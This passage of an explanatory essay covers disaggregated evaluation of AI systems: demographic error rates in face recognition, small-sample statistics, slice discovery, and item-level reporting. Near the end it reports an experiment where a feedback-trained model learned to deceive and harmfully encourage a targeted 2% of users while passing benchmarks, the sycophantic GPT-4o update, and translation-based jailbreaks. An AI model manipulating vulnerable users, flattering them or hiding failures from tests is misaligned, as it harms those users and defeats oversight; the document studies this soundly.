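The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return at least one candidate at or above the threshold. When this rate is small, it roughly equals the false match rate multiplied by the number of photographs in the database. At a false match rate of 0.00003, about 3% of such searches would return a false positive in a database of 1,000 photographs, and about 95% would in a database of 100,000. Operators of large databases therefore need much stricter thresholds.

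The formula does not fit every product. Grother and colleagues found that some highly accurate search algorithms, including one from the company Idemia, had no detectable difference in false positives between groups. These algorithms also had roughly the same false positive rate whatever the size of the database. A search algorithm can use the enrolled photographs to correct for differences between groups, which a system that compares only two photographs cannot do.

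Whether testers find a difference depends on which groups they compare. In controlled search trials, NIST's *Identification error characteristics by race and sex* (2019) compared Black men with white men, and men with women within each race. The trials enrolled up to 1.6 million people, but they used only mugshots of people aged about 20 to 40 and included no Asian or American Indian group.

NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, gives one example in which searches for East Asian women produced false positives about 200 times as often as searches for Eastern European women. In another, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women.

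NIST warns that these figures depend on who is in the database. The database held 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many chances of a false match with someone from her own group. If the simple formula applies, the remaining factor of about 60 is due to the algorithm. The imbalance can also hide part of a gap. In one NIST example, the rate was 19 times as high for West African women, although the database held only 10,675 of them. Per enrolled woman, the rate would be about 50 times as high.

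### The British police database

British police forces try to identify unknown suspects by searching the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies*, which the Home Office published in December 2025, evaluated the Cognitec software used for these searches. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. They included 98 Asian, 111 Black and 168 white people. The laboratory searched for the volunteers among about 180,000 custody photographs, divided equally between men and women of the three ethnic groups.

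In 3,513 searches, the volunteer was also in the reference database. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them, or 99.9%. But a search with no threshold always returns candidates, even when the right person is not in the database. The laboratory therefore ran another 3,914 searches for volunteers it had left out of the database, and counted how often the software returned anyone at or above various thresholds.

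| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

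At a threshold of 0.8, the software found 99% of the people it should have found and gave false positives in only 2.7% of the other searches overall. The false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women but only 0.4% for Black men, so a breakdown by ethnicity alone would have made the problem look similar for both sexes. At 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but the software found the right person for only 86.9% of Black volunteers, compared with 91.3% of white and 97.9% of Asian volunteers.

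The size of the gap also depends on whether it is expressed as a ratio or a difference. At a threshold of 0.8, Black women had about 100 times the false positive rate of white women, 9.9% against 0.1%. At 0.75 the ratio was only 12, but the difference was 35 percentage points, up from about 10. The evidence for a gap is much stronger than the evidence for the ratio of 100, which is very imprecise. White volunteers probably accounted for about 1,640 of the searches, and 0.04% of that is less than one search, so their false positive rate seems to come from a single false positive.

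Repeated searches for the same people add to the uncertainty. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, who probably accounted for about 590 searches. If those searches had been independent, the standard error of the 9.9% rate would have been about 1.2 percentage points. The laboratory reports a standard error of 2.6 points, roughly what 130 independent searches would give.

These false positives mainly affect people already in the database, who may become suspects because they resemble somebody else. The laboratory estimated who would appear at the top of the list if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. At a threshold of 0.7, 9% of the wrong top candidates would be Black women, who made up about 1% of those arrests. This result partly reflects the test database, which included as many Black women as white men.

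The software could perform worse in real use than in the test. The volunteers' photographs were generally good, while images of unknown suspects vary in quality. The national database is also about a hundred times larger than the test database, which would produce many more false positives at the same threshold if the software compares each image with every database photograph separately.

### Which threshold the police used

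Police leaders had known about the problem for more than a year, according to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. They learned in September 2024, from an earlier review by the laboratory, that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a potential match from 56% to 14%.

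That fall does not show how many correct matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the rate of correct matches by only about 8 percentage points. Real searches returned three-quarters fewer potential matches after the change, so either most of the lost matches were wrong or real photographs produce much lower scores than the volunteers' did. To tell which, the police would need to know how many of the lost matches were correct.

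The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use in December 2025, so outsiders cannot tell which row of the laboratory's table is closest to police practice. The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but there is no known count of people whom police questioned after a false match. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm, would test it early in 2026 and expected to start using it that year.

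### The industry's reply

Parker argued that NIST's 2019 results were much better than press coverage suggested. The most accurate algorithms had "undetectable" differences between groups, and important US agencies already used products from the companies that supplied them. Even the groups with higher false match rates usually had rates below 1%. NIST also accepts any algorithm a developer submits, including early prototypes that may never go on sale. *The Critics Were Wrong*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, also defended the best algorithms but conceded that most of those tested performed better on men and on people with lighter skin.

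A rate of 1% is not tiny in a search, though Parker is right that a large ratio between two tiny rates can exaggerate the harm. Parker gives the 250 passengers on a flight as an example of a database small enough to limit false positives. Suppose an airline used the Imperial algorithm at the threshold in the earlier example, and all 250 passengers had the same sex, age band and country of birth as a man who was not booked on the flight. The search formula gives a 0.8% chance of a false match if they were all born in Poland and a 31% chance if they were all born in Vietnam. Few flights are so uniform, and the airline could raise the threshold, but it would then turn away more real passengers.

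Parker also quotes NIST's view that differences in false positives are "immaterial" in police investigations, because a search with no threshold returns a fixed number of candidates for officers to review. In the same NIST passage, Grother and colleagues add that the outcome then depends on the human reviewers, and cite evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces. The British test partly supports NIST's view, but the argument is much weaker for a force that sets a threshold. With no threshold and equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 20% of the wrong top candidates and white men 13%. With a threshold of 0.7, the figures were 37% and 4%.

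The claim about the best algorithms was tested again when Britain chose an Idemia product as the replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and the same numbers of searches. Every correct match scored at least 3,981 and every wrong candidate scored at most 3,051, so any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981 gave no errors for any group. This is a great improvement on the old software and supports Parker's view that large gaps are not inevitable.

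The perfect results do not show that the gaps have gone, because the laboratory found the error-free range of thresholds using the same data. With other photographs, the range might be narrower or disappear. At a looser threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 3.5% for white volunteers, 6.6% for Black volunteers and 9.1% for Black women. The laboratory did not find these ethnic differences statistically significant, but with only 111 Black volunteers, the test could easily have missed a real difference of that size.

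The Home Office told Wilding and Boffey that the new algorithm "has no statistically significant bias". That claim is too broad, because the laboratory found significant differences by age at the looser threshold, and by sex and ethnicity in missed matches at a much stricter one. The test could also have missed a rare problem at the thresholds where it found no errors. If one Black woman in a hundred were prone to false matches at those thresholds, a test with 60 Black women would have a 55% chance of including none of these women.

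## Choosing the groups and finding those nobody labelled

NIST and the National Physical Laboratory could break results down by sex, age and ethnicity because they had those labels and good reason to think they mattered. For most failures, evaluators have no such list of groups. The second of the four conditions is that failures cluster in groups that people can name in advance or find afterwards. Evaluators need foresight and a lot of data to name the groups in advance, and a supply of failures to study if they are to find them afterwards.

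### Naming groups in advance

Barocas and colleagues distinguish exploratory evaluations, which look for gaps worth investigating, from confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis and must account for everything else that could affect performance. They regard most well-known disaggregated evaluations as exploratory, because confirmatory designs are so difficult.

Evaluators also have to choose between social categories, such as race and gender, and observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. Gaps between social categories matter in their own right, but guessing someone's race or gender from a photograph can be inaccurate and insulting. Observable properties avoid some of these problems and may be closer to the cause of an error. They still need definitions, such as how short hair must be to count as "short", and evaluators can't tell from a gap between hairstyles whether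 the system serves women worse than men.

Other factors can distort a comparison. In one comparison, NIST found more missed matches for Asian people than for Black or white people, but this may have been because the groups differed in how much time had passed between the two photographs in each pair. An evaluator can remove such a factor by holding it constant, for example by testing only people without glasses, but the test would then miss any failure that glasses cause, including one that affects women more than men. It is safer to test a range of values for each factor and report the results for each value separately, which multiplies the number of groups.

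Developers know their systems best, but Barocas and colleagues note that few well-known disaggregated evaluations come from them, perhaps because they seldom publish their own. To remedy this, Mitchell and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) that each model come with a short document giving results for single groups and for combinations such as gender with age. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) lists the proposal's nine sections. In one, developers name the factors that could affect performance, including cameras and surroundings as well as groups of people. In another, they report results for each factor and for combinations of factors.

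A model card can only cover the factors its writer thought of, and Mitchell and colleagues called for research on discovering groups automatically. Reporting results by group is also only a recommendation. *Position* (2026), a paper on fairness failures in generative models, proposes "Fairness Cards" that would make this compulsory.

### The cost of small groups

An error rate measured on a sample differs from the true rate by chance. If a system fails on a fraction p of n independent test items, the 95% confidence interval (a range calculated so that it contains the true rate in about 95% of samples) extends on either side of p by roughly

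1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For Microsoft's 20.8% error on about 271 darker-skinned women in Gender Shades, the formula gives 4.8 percentage points. The same rate in groups of other sizes would have these margins:

| People in the group | Margin around 20.8% |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±15.9 points |
| 100 | ±8.0 points |
| 271 | ±4.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 10,000 | ±0.8 points |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. With 25 people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 37%.

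Combining properties quickly produces groups this small. Ten yes-or-no properties make 2^10 = 1,024 groups, so having 271 people in each would require about 277,500 people, even if the groups were equal in size. Real groups are very unequal. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy and colleagues use a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women. Of these women, 620 are over 80, and only 6 of those 620 are Hispanic. Sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories give 32 groups, and nearly half of them have fewer than 25 patients. Evaluators usually leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category, which may combine people whom the system treats very differently.

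### Borrowing data from similar groups

Herlihy and colleagues use results from the whole test set to improve the estimate for each group. The 6 Hispanic women over 80 are a tiny sample, but the other women, the other Hispanic patients and the other patients over 80 may provide some information about them. The model has the form

error of a group = baseline + an adjustment for each of its properties + an adjustment for that exact combination

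It can also include other facts about a group, such as how often its members had been in hospital. A computer chooses the adjustments that bring the predictions close to the measured rates, giving larger groups more weight. It also adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the adjustments. The model reproduces each group's measured rate if there is no penalty, and predicts the same rate for every group if the penalty is very large. The researchers choose a penalty between these extremes by checking which value best predicts held-back data.

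They tested the method on samples of 5,000 drawn from about 74,000 hospital admissions, comparing each estimate with the rate in the full data. The estimates were much more accurate than separate calculations for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true rate about as often as they should. Collecting about 56% more data would also narrow the intervals by 20%, so an estimate from 6 patients would still be much less precise than one from 271.

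The gain depends on groups being similar to other groups that share their properties. A simpler technique, empirical Bayes, was about as accurate in the same tests and makes the effect easy to calculate. It moves each measured rate toward the average:

estimate = average + w × (measured rate − average)

Here w is the variance between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's sampling variance. Suppose the average error is 5%, true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 3 points, and one group has a measured error of 20%. With 25 people in that group, w is about 0.32 and the estimate is 9.8%. The estimate rises to 17.6% with 271 people and 19.7% with 2,500.

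The correction improves the estimate if the 20% was a fluke, but hides most of the problem if the group really is an exception. Microsoft's results in Gender Shades include such an exception. The error for darker-skinned women was 20.8%, while adding the separate effects of gender (1.7 points) and skin type (6.0 points) would predict 7.7%. Structured regression can represent such a case through the adjustment for the exact combination, but the penalty shrinks that adjustment unless the group's own data are strong. The method therefore suits a general survey of many groups better than a search for one group for which the system is unusually dangerous.

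Herlihy and colleagues also reanalysed the speech recognition data in which five commercial systems made more errors for Black speakers. The data contain 4,282 recordings of only 105 people. When the team treated the recordings as independent, race and gender seemed to have a combined effect beyond their separate ones. The evidence for this extra effect disappeared when they first averaged each speaker's recordings, but they did not conclude that there was no such effect. They were equally cautious about missed high-risk patients in the diabetes data, where wide, overlapping intervals showed that the sample was too small to tell whether the groups differed.

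### False alarms from many comparisons

Suppose a system has the same 5% error rate in all 1,024 groups, and each group has 25 test items. The chance of 4 or more errors in any one group is about 3.4%, so around 35 groups will have a measured error rate of at least 16%, more than three times the true rate. If a report listed the ten worst groups, all ten would be there by chance.

A stricter standard of evidence reduces false alarms. Dividing the usual 5% significance level by 1,024 keeps the chance of any false alarm below about 5%, but it raises the multiplier in the interval formula from 1.96 to about 4.06. Each group then needs about 4.3 times as much data to keep the same margin of error.

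Choosing the groups after seeing the errors makes matters worse. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the extreme case, which is the group of all the people a classifier got wrong. For any imperfect classifier, that group's error rate is 100%, but the group doesn't help predict whether the classifier will get the next person wrong. Barocas and colleagues give a similar warning about programs that search for combinations of properties shared by badly served people, and suggest using such searches to generate hypotheses for a confirmatory evaluation. If a group found in one half of the data really is badly served, its error rate should also be high in the other half, provided that half contains enough of its members.

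### Gaps with an innocent explanation

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible predictor will generally perform differently across groups whose members differ in other ways. A real gap in performance therefore does not necessarily mean that the model could do better for one group.

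A model might misread a medical test 1% of the time when the result is clear and 20% of the time when it is borderline, whoever the patient is. If 10% of group A's results and 40% of group B's are borderline, the model's error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% for group A and 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 20% = 8.6% for group B. Group B's error rate is about three times group A's, even though the model treats patients with the same result identically.

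Pfohl and colleagues recommend making a controlled comparison as well as the ordinary one. The evaluator reweights the whole population so that it has the same mix of results as group B, then compares its error with group B's. In this example the difference would be zero, so the mix of results explains the gap. The researchers also applied the method to US census data. Differences in people's other recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups in predictions of income than in predictions of public health insurance.

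The controlled comparison cannot show that the model is good. A careless developer might have trained the model on too few borderline cases, and the reweighted difference would still be zero. The comparison also cannot correct a biased sample without assumptions about how the bias arose. If a hospital's records omit many sick members of one group, a model may predict those records well and still fail for the missing patients.

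The ordinary rate still matters more for detecting danger, because group B's patients face an 8.6% error rate whatever the explanation. But a developer would learn from the reweighted comparison that "borderline result" describes the failure better than "group B" does, and so is a better guide to fixing it.

### Groups missing from the records

All of these methods need a label for each group. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain unrecognised subgroups on which a model may perform differently. For example, their collapsed-lung model did much worse on patients without a chest drain. The dataset had labels for 14 conditions but none for chest drains.

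A radiologist found the problem by looking through the model's mistakes and noticing how many of the missed cases had no drain. The team then labelled the collapsed-lung cases in the test set by whether they had a drain, and measured the model's performance on each group. This approach, which they call error auditing, requires no list of groups in advance, but it depends on someone recognising a pattern. They point out that an auditor could easily miss a group that is rare but medically important.

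They also tried writing a fuller list of subgroups beforehand and having a radiologist label them. One model found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the 90.0% reflects about four missed cases and has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points. Such a list is also limited by its author's knowledge, and a new treatment can make it out of date.

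The researchers' third approach was to group the images automatically. Each X-ray model represents an image internally as a list of numbers, and they used k-means, a standard algorithm, to cluster images with similar lists. They then compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among collapsed-lung cases, 17% of those in the high-error cluster had chest drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A person comparing the two sets of images would have a good chance of noticing the difference.

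The same method was nearly useless on a dataset of bone and joint X-rays. The model's AUC was 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Yet these cases made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, so a person comparing the clusters would have seen little difference.

Hidden stratification is still a problem in medical imaging. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have about each image. A hospital may record a patient's age and sex but not the quirks of its scanner.

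### Clustering the errors

Slice discovery is the general name for automatic searches of this kind, a "slice" being a subgroup of the data. A useful method has to find groups with high error rates whose members also share something that a person can understand. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a method with three steps:

1. A separate model, trained on images paired with text, turns each test image into a list of numbers called an embedding. It places images and phrases with similar meanings close together.
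2. A statistical model divides the images into slices. It favours slices whose images have similar embeddings, the same correct label and the same prediction from the system under test, such as pictures of empty sky that the system labelled "bird". An adjustable setting determines how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embeddings.
3. The program averages the embeddings in each slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches what remains.

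The researchers built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Each contained a known slice on which a model performed badly. They then checked whether the ten most typical members of a discovered slice belonged to the known one. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On ordinary photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

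The best method tested missed almost two-thirds of the slices, and these were fairly easy targets. A "rare" slice made up 1% to 10% of its class, and models trained for the test were included only if they were at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could give developers a false sense of security. Finding no bad slice is only weak evidence that none exists.

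Their comparison of embeddings helps explain the mixed results with X-rays. Earlier methods usually clustered the internal representation of the model under test. On photographs, this was nearly 15 percentage points less precise than using a general-purpose embedding. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives a likely reason. Training encourages a network to ignore details irrelevant to its task, such as how a technician took the image, so if one of those details causes errors, the network's representation may no longer contain it. The disadvantage was much smaller when the model had learned to rely on a misleading clue. A model that uses chest drains to detect collapsed lungs has to represent the drains, so clustering could find them.

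### Slices in language model errors

Most of this work has dealt with images. *BehaviorBox* (2025), which looks for fine-grained differences in performance between language models, notes that earlier methods covered only a few narrow language tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to decide which tests to rerun after a change to a system built on a language model. It describes one earlier text method as limited to classification and to models that read text without generating it.

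Grouping text also requires choosing what counts as similar. *AIA²* (2026), which concerns models that locate names and other entities in text, combines clustering by meaning with clustering by the model's outputs. It explains that using meaning alone ignores how the model behaves, while using outputs alone puts unrelated inputs together.

In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) add a person to the search for slices. Their method picks out examples that might belong together, asks the person to confirm or reject them, and uses the answers to choose the next examples. For instance, when they asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north and told it to reply in one word, it answered "Montreal", though London is further north. The model also wrongly answered that someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris would go south. The two mistakes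 may belong to one slice, in which the model treats colder places as more northern.

The researchers tested this on online comments labelled for toxicity, using the internal representations of Llama-3.1-8B. A few hundred human answers were enough to recognise comments about women or Christians accurately. Slices based on readers' reactions, such as disagreement or sadness, were much harder to recognise, and some improved little with fewer than 1,000 answers. The best result for the "disagree" slice was 85.8% accuracy with 250 labelled examples out of 12,504.

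That saves a lot of labour, but accuracy is also an average. If a fifth of the comments belonged to the slice, a program that always answered "no" would be 80% accurate without finding any of them. How the scores vary between groups matters more than the best score. Comments about Christians tend to share words, while comments that readers disagree with can be about anything. The dangerous cases in a general-purpose model may be more like the second group, since they could share a situation rather than a vocabulary.

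### Why a program cannot always check every group

A computer could in principle check every combination of properties on a fixed list. Kearns and colleagues show why checking single properties is not enough. Suppose race and gender each have two equally common values, and a classifier accepts all Black men and white women but rejects all Black women and white men. It accepts half of all men, women, Black people and white people, so it looks fair when the results are broken down by race or gender alone.

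Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, describe a similar court case. Five Black women sued General Motors over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women but had no visible effect on women as a whole. The court did not allow a claim on behalf of Black women specifically, and the judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

The number of possible groups is also a computational problem. A group can require each yes-or-no property to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, so ten properties give 3^10 = 59,049 possible groups. A computer can check those easily, but thirty properties give about 206 trillion. Could a more efficient program find the worst group without checking them all?

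Kearns and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a known problem in machine learning. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants but 80% of a group that makes up a tenth of them. Someone who knew about the group could predict the classifier's decisions by guessing "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else. These guesses would be right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The advantage over chance is twice the group's share multiplied by the gap between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, here 2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.06. Conversely, any simple rule that predicts the decisions better than chance reveals a group that the classifier treats differently. The same argument applies to false positives if the auditor looks only at applicants who should be rejected.

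Finding the worst group is therefore as hard as agnostic learning, which means finding a simple rule that predicts somewhat better than chance when no simple rule is perfect. A single counterexample can't eliminate a candidate rule, because even the best rule makes mistakes. A program also can't always build the rule one property at a time, because each property may be uninformative by itself, as race and gender were in the example. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient program can solve the problem for every dataset, even when the groups are simple combinations of yes-or-no properties.

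The result concerns the worst case, and ordinary learning methods often succeed on real data. Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search for badly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected properties, and they trained classifiers with roughly equal false positive rates across the groups this search could find. Hsu and colleagues object that these methods come with no guarantee, so a failed search does not prove that the classifier is fair. They found an efficient method with a guarantee for bell-shaped data, but only for groups on one side of a dividing line through the centre of the population, which each contain half the population. They show that the problem remains hard for dividing lines in general under standard cryptographic assumptions, even if the auditor only wants to know whether a badly treated group exists.

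The definition of unfairness in this work limits the detection of rare dangers more immediately than computing time does. Both papers multiply the gap by the group's share of the population, because nobody can measure tiny groups reliably. A group that makes up 0.1% of inputs, with a failure rate 50 points above the average, scores 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. A group that makes up half the population, with a gap of 0.1 points, gets the same score. An auditor could solve the computational problem perfectly and still miss a small group in which the system fails half the time.

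### The need for observed failures

Slice discovery starts from a system's mistakes and needs enough of them to form a pattern, but a system that rarely fails provides few. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) recommends searching held-out data, because modern networks make too few mistakes on their training data for those mistakes to be informative. *CB-SLICE* (2026) outperformed earlier methods at recovering known slices in image classifiers. It builds its slices only from misclassified examples, which probably explains the improvement but also means it can't find slices when there are no such examples.

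Suppose a model behaves dangerously on 1% of the inputs in a group that makes up 0.1% of its use, which is one failure in 100,000 uses overall. A random test of 10,000 inputs would include about 10 from the group and would have a 90% chance of producing no failures. If a tester suspected the group and drew all 10,000 inputs from it, they would find about 100 failures. A tester who didn't suspect the group would need about 10 million random inputs to find as many.

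## What breakdowns show about language models

In 2023 Burnell and colleagues recommended breaking down results by feature, building benchmarks that vary those features systematically, and publishing a system's result on every test item, with the item's labels. Breakdowns help people who already have a group in mind. Outsiders can also use the item-by-item results to look for groups that the original testers never considered.

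Some of Burnell and colleagues' examples come from outside face analysis. An AI system for breast cancer screening did better overall than six radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six detected, and its developers could not easily explain why. An image classifier that seemed excellent at recognising ships and horses relied on backgrounds and on watermarks naming the picture's source. Burnell and colleagues also conceded that labelling items takes a lot of work, and that many researchers fear others will find flaws in their systems or publish first.

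### Item-by-item results since 2023

A 2018 analysis found that 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Since then researchers have built much better tools for sharing results, but most published scores are still bare averages. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), every benchmark run produces item-by-item data, which testers routinely discard once they have computed the overall score. The paper introduces an archive called OpenEval, with 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000 test items.

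*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu et al., 2026) offers a common file format and a public database that held more than 200,000 overall results by May 2026. Outputs for individual test items go in an optional companion file, and the team describes such data as rare in current reporting. Even the overall results are hard to compare. LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same knowledge benchmark because different testers used different software.

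*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) audited about 102,000 published results. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had measured the same thing, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold about half the time. A gap of a few points between two groups is weak evidence of a real difference if changing the testing software can produce a larger gap.

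Canada's innovation department (ISED) wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?* for an international network of government testing bodies. The guidance recommends confidence intervals with almost every result, but its list of minimum disclosures does not include results by group. It also advises testers to keep a large share of their test items secret, because models may otherwise be trained on them.

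That is a good reason for secrecy, but it conflicts with what Burnell and colleagues wanted. Testers could compromise by publishing each item's labels and result without its text. Outsiders could then calculate the error rate of any labelled group, but they couldn't notice something like a watermark.

### A failure aimed at 2% of users

Some failures depend on who is using the model. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations and ratings, then trained the model to give more answers like those with the best ratings.

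In one set of therapy-like conversations, some simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and gave the model good ratings when it encouraged them. The researchers called these users "gameable". When every user was gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When only 2% were, it learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged them while still giving the others appropriate advice.

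The team then ran public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training. The benchmarks contained no such users, so the model's behavior toward them could not affect the average. Breaking down the results would not have helped either, because there was no row for the users the model was harming. The problem was milder in Gender Shades, because the older face datasets contained at least a few darker-skinned women.

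Adding standard safety examples to the training data made the benchmark scores misleading in another way. Even at 75% of the data, these examples did little to reduce harmful advice in the therapy conversations, but they improved the scores. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have concluded that the added examples worked.

The experiment shows that training can produce a concentrated failure that standard tests miss. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because the users were simulated and the model was small. Unlike a real tester, the researchers also knew where to look, because they had created the vulnerable group themselves. When other language models read conversations like those used in training, which only a developer has, they could spot the most blatant harm but often missed subtler manipulation.

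### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Within months, OpenAI had a related problem in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

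In its review of 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It suspected that this signal, combined with several other changes that had each looked beneficial, had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

Before the release, the aggregate results were good. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, including tests of behaviour, and in a small trial against the old version, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them explicitly identified sycophancy, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured it. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the good results despite the testers' unease, and later said this was the wrong decision.

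OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release even when the metrics looked good, and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes.

The GPT-4o update was more flattering to users in general, so OpenAI could have split its ratings by country, age or topic and still seen approval everywhere. The ratings measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, most users got good advice and a few got terrible advice, which an average can hide. OpenAI needed a different measurement before any breakdown could be useful, and the first hint of the problem came from people who had talked to the model at length.

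The harm from flattery could still be concentrated among some users. Excessive praise does little harm to a person asking for comments on a poem but could do great harm to a person with delusions. In its review, OpenAI mentioned mental health and emotional over-reliance as safety concerns.

### Users in crisis

Six months later, the company published estimates of how many users were in such situations. The shares in this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, a figure from OpenAI's chief executive that Raicu cites alongside the estimates in *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

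| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

These figures are the sizes of the groups, not how often ChatGPT failed them. Groups this small can have little effect on an average. If ChatGPT had given a bad answer to every message with signs of psychosis or mania, its overall rate of bad answers would have risen by only 0.01 percentage points.

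Estimates of how many messages fall into a rare group are uncertain, because a program has to pick those messages out. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That adds about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one in twelve flagged messages is correctly flagged. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and warns that its estimates may change materially.

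OpenAI therefore also tested its models on difficult conversations chosen in advance. On more than 1,000 conversations about mental health, an updated version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. For emotional reliance, the figures were 97% and 50%. These results probably exaggerate the improvement. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI built both tests around cases that its existing models had not handled ideally. A model that fails partly by chance will tend to do better on a second attempt at the questions it got wrong, even if nobody has improved it.

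Clinicians who compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o found that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers, a smaller but still large improvement. They agreed with one another about whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, and their judgments can't be checked against a record the way a face match can.

Before the failures, the standard safety tests that every new OpenAI model had to pass covered only one of these groups, suicide and self-harm. OpenAI added emotional reliance and other mental health emergencies only in October 2025. Both already had well-known names, and psychiatrists could have suggested them long before. More than 170 clinicians helped once OpenAI asked.

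### Languages

Language is the clearest example of a group that testers chose in advance. Developers train and test their models mostly in English, so researchers had reason to expect weaker safeguards in other languages. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which measures refusals of harmful requests in Somali, cites earlier work in which people got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into languages with little training data.

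*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how the international network of AI safety institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages in 2025. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Another language model graded the answers, and people then checked its grades.

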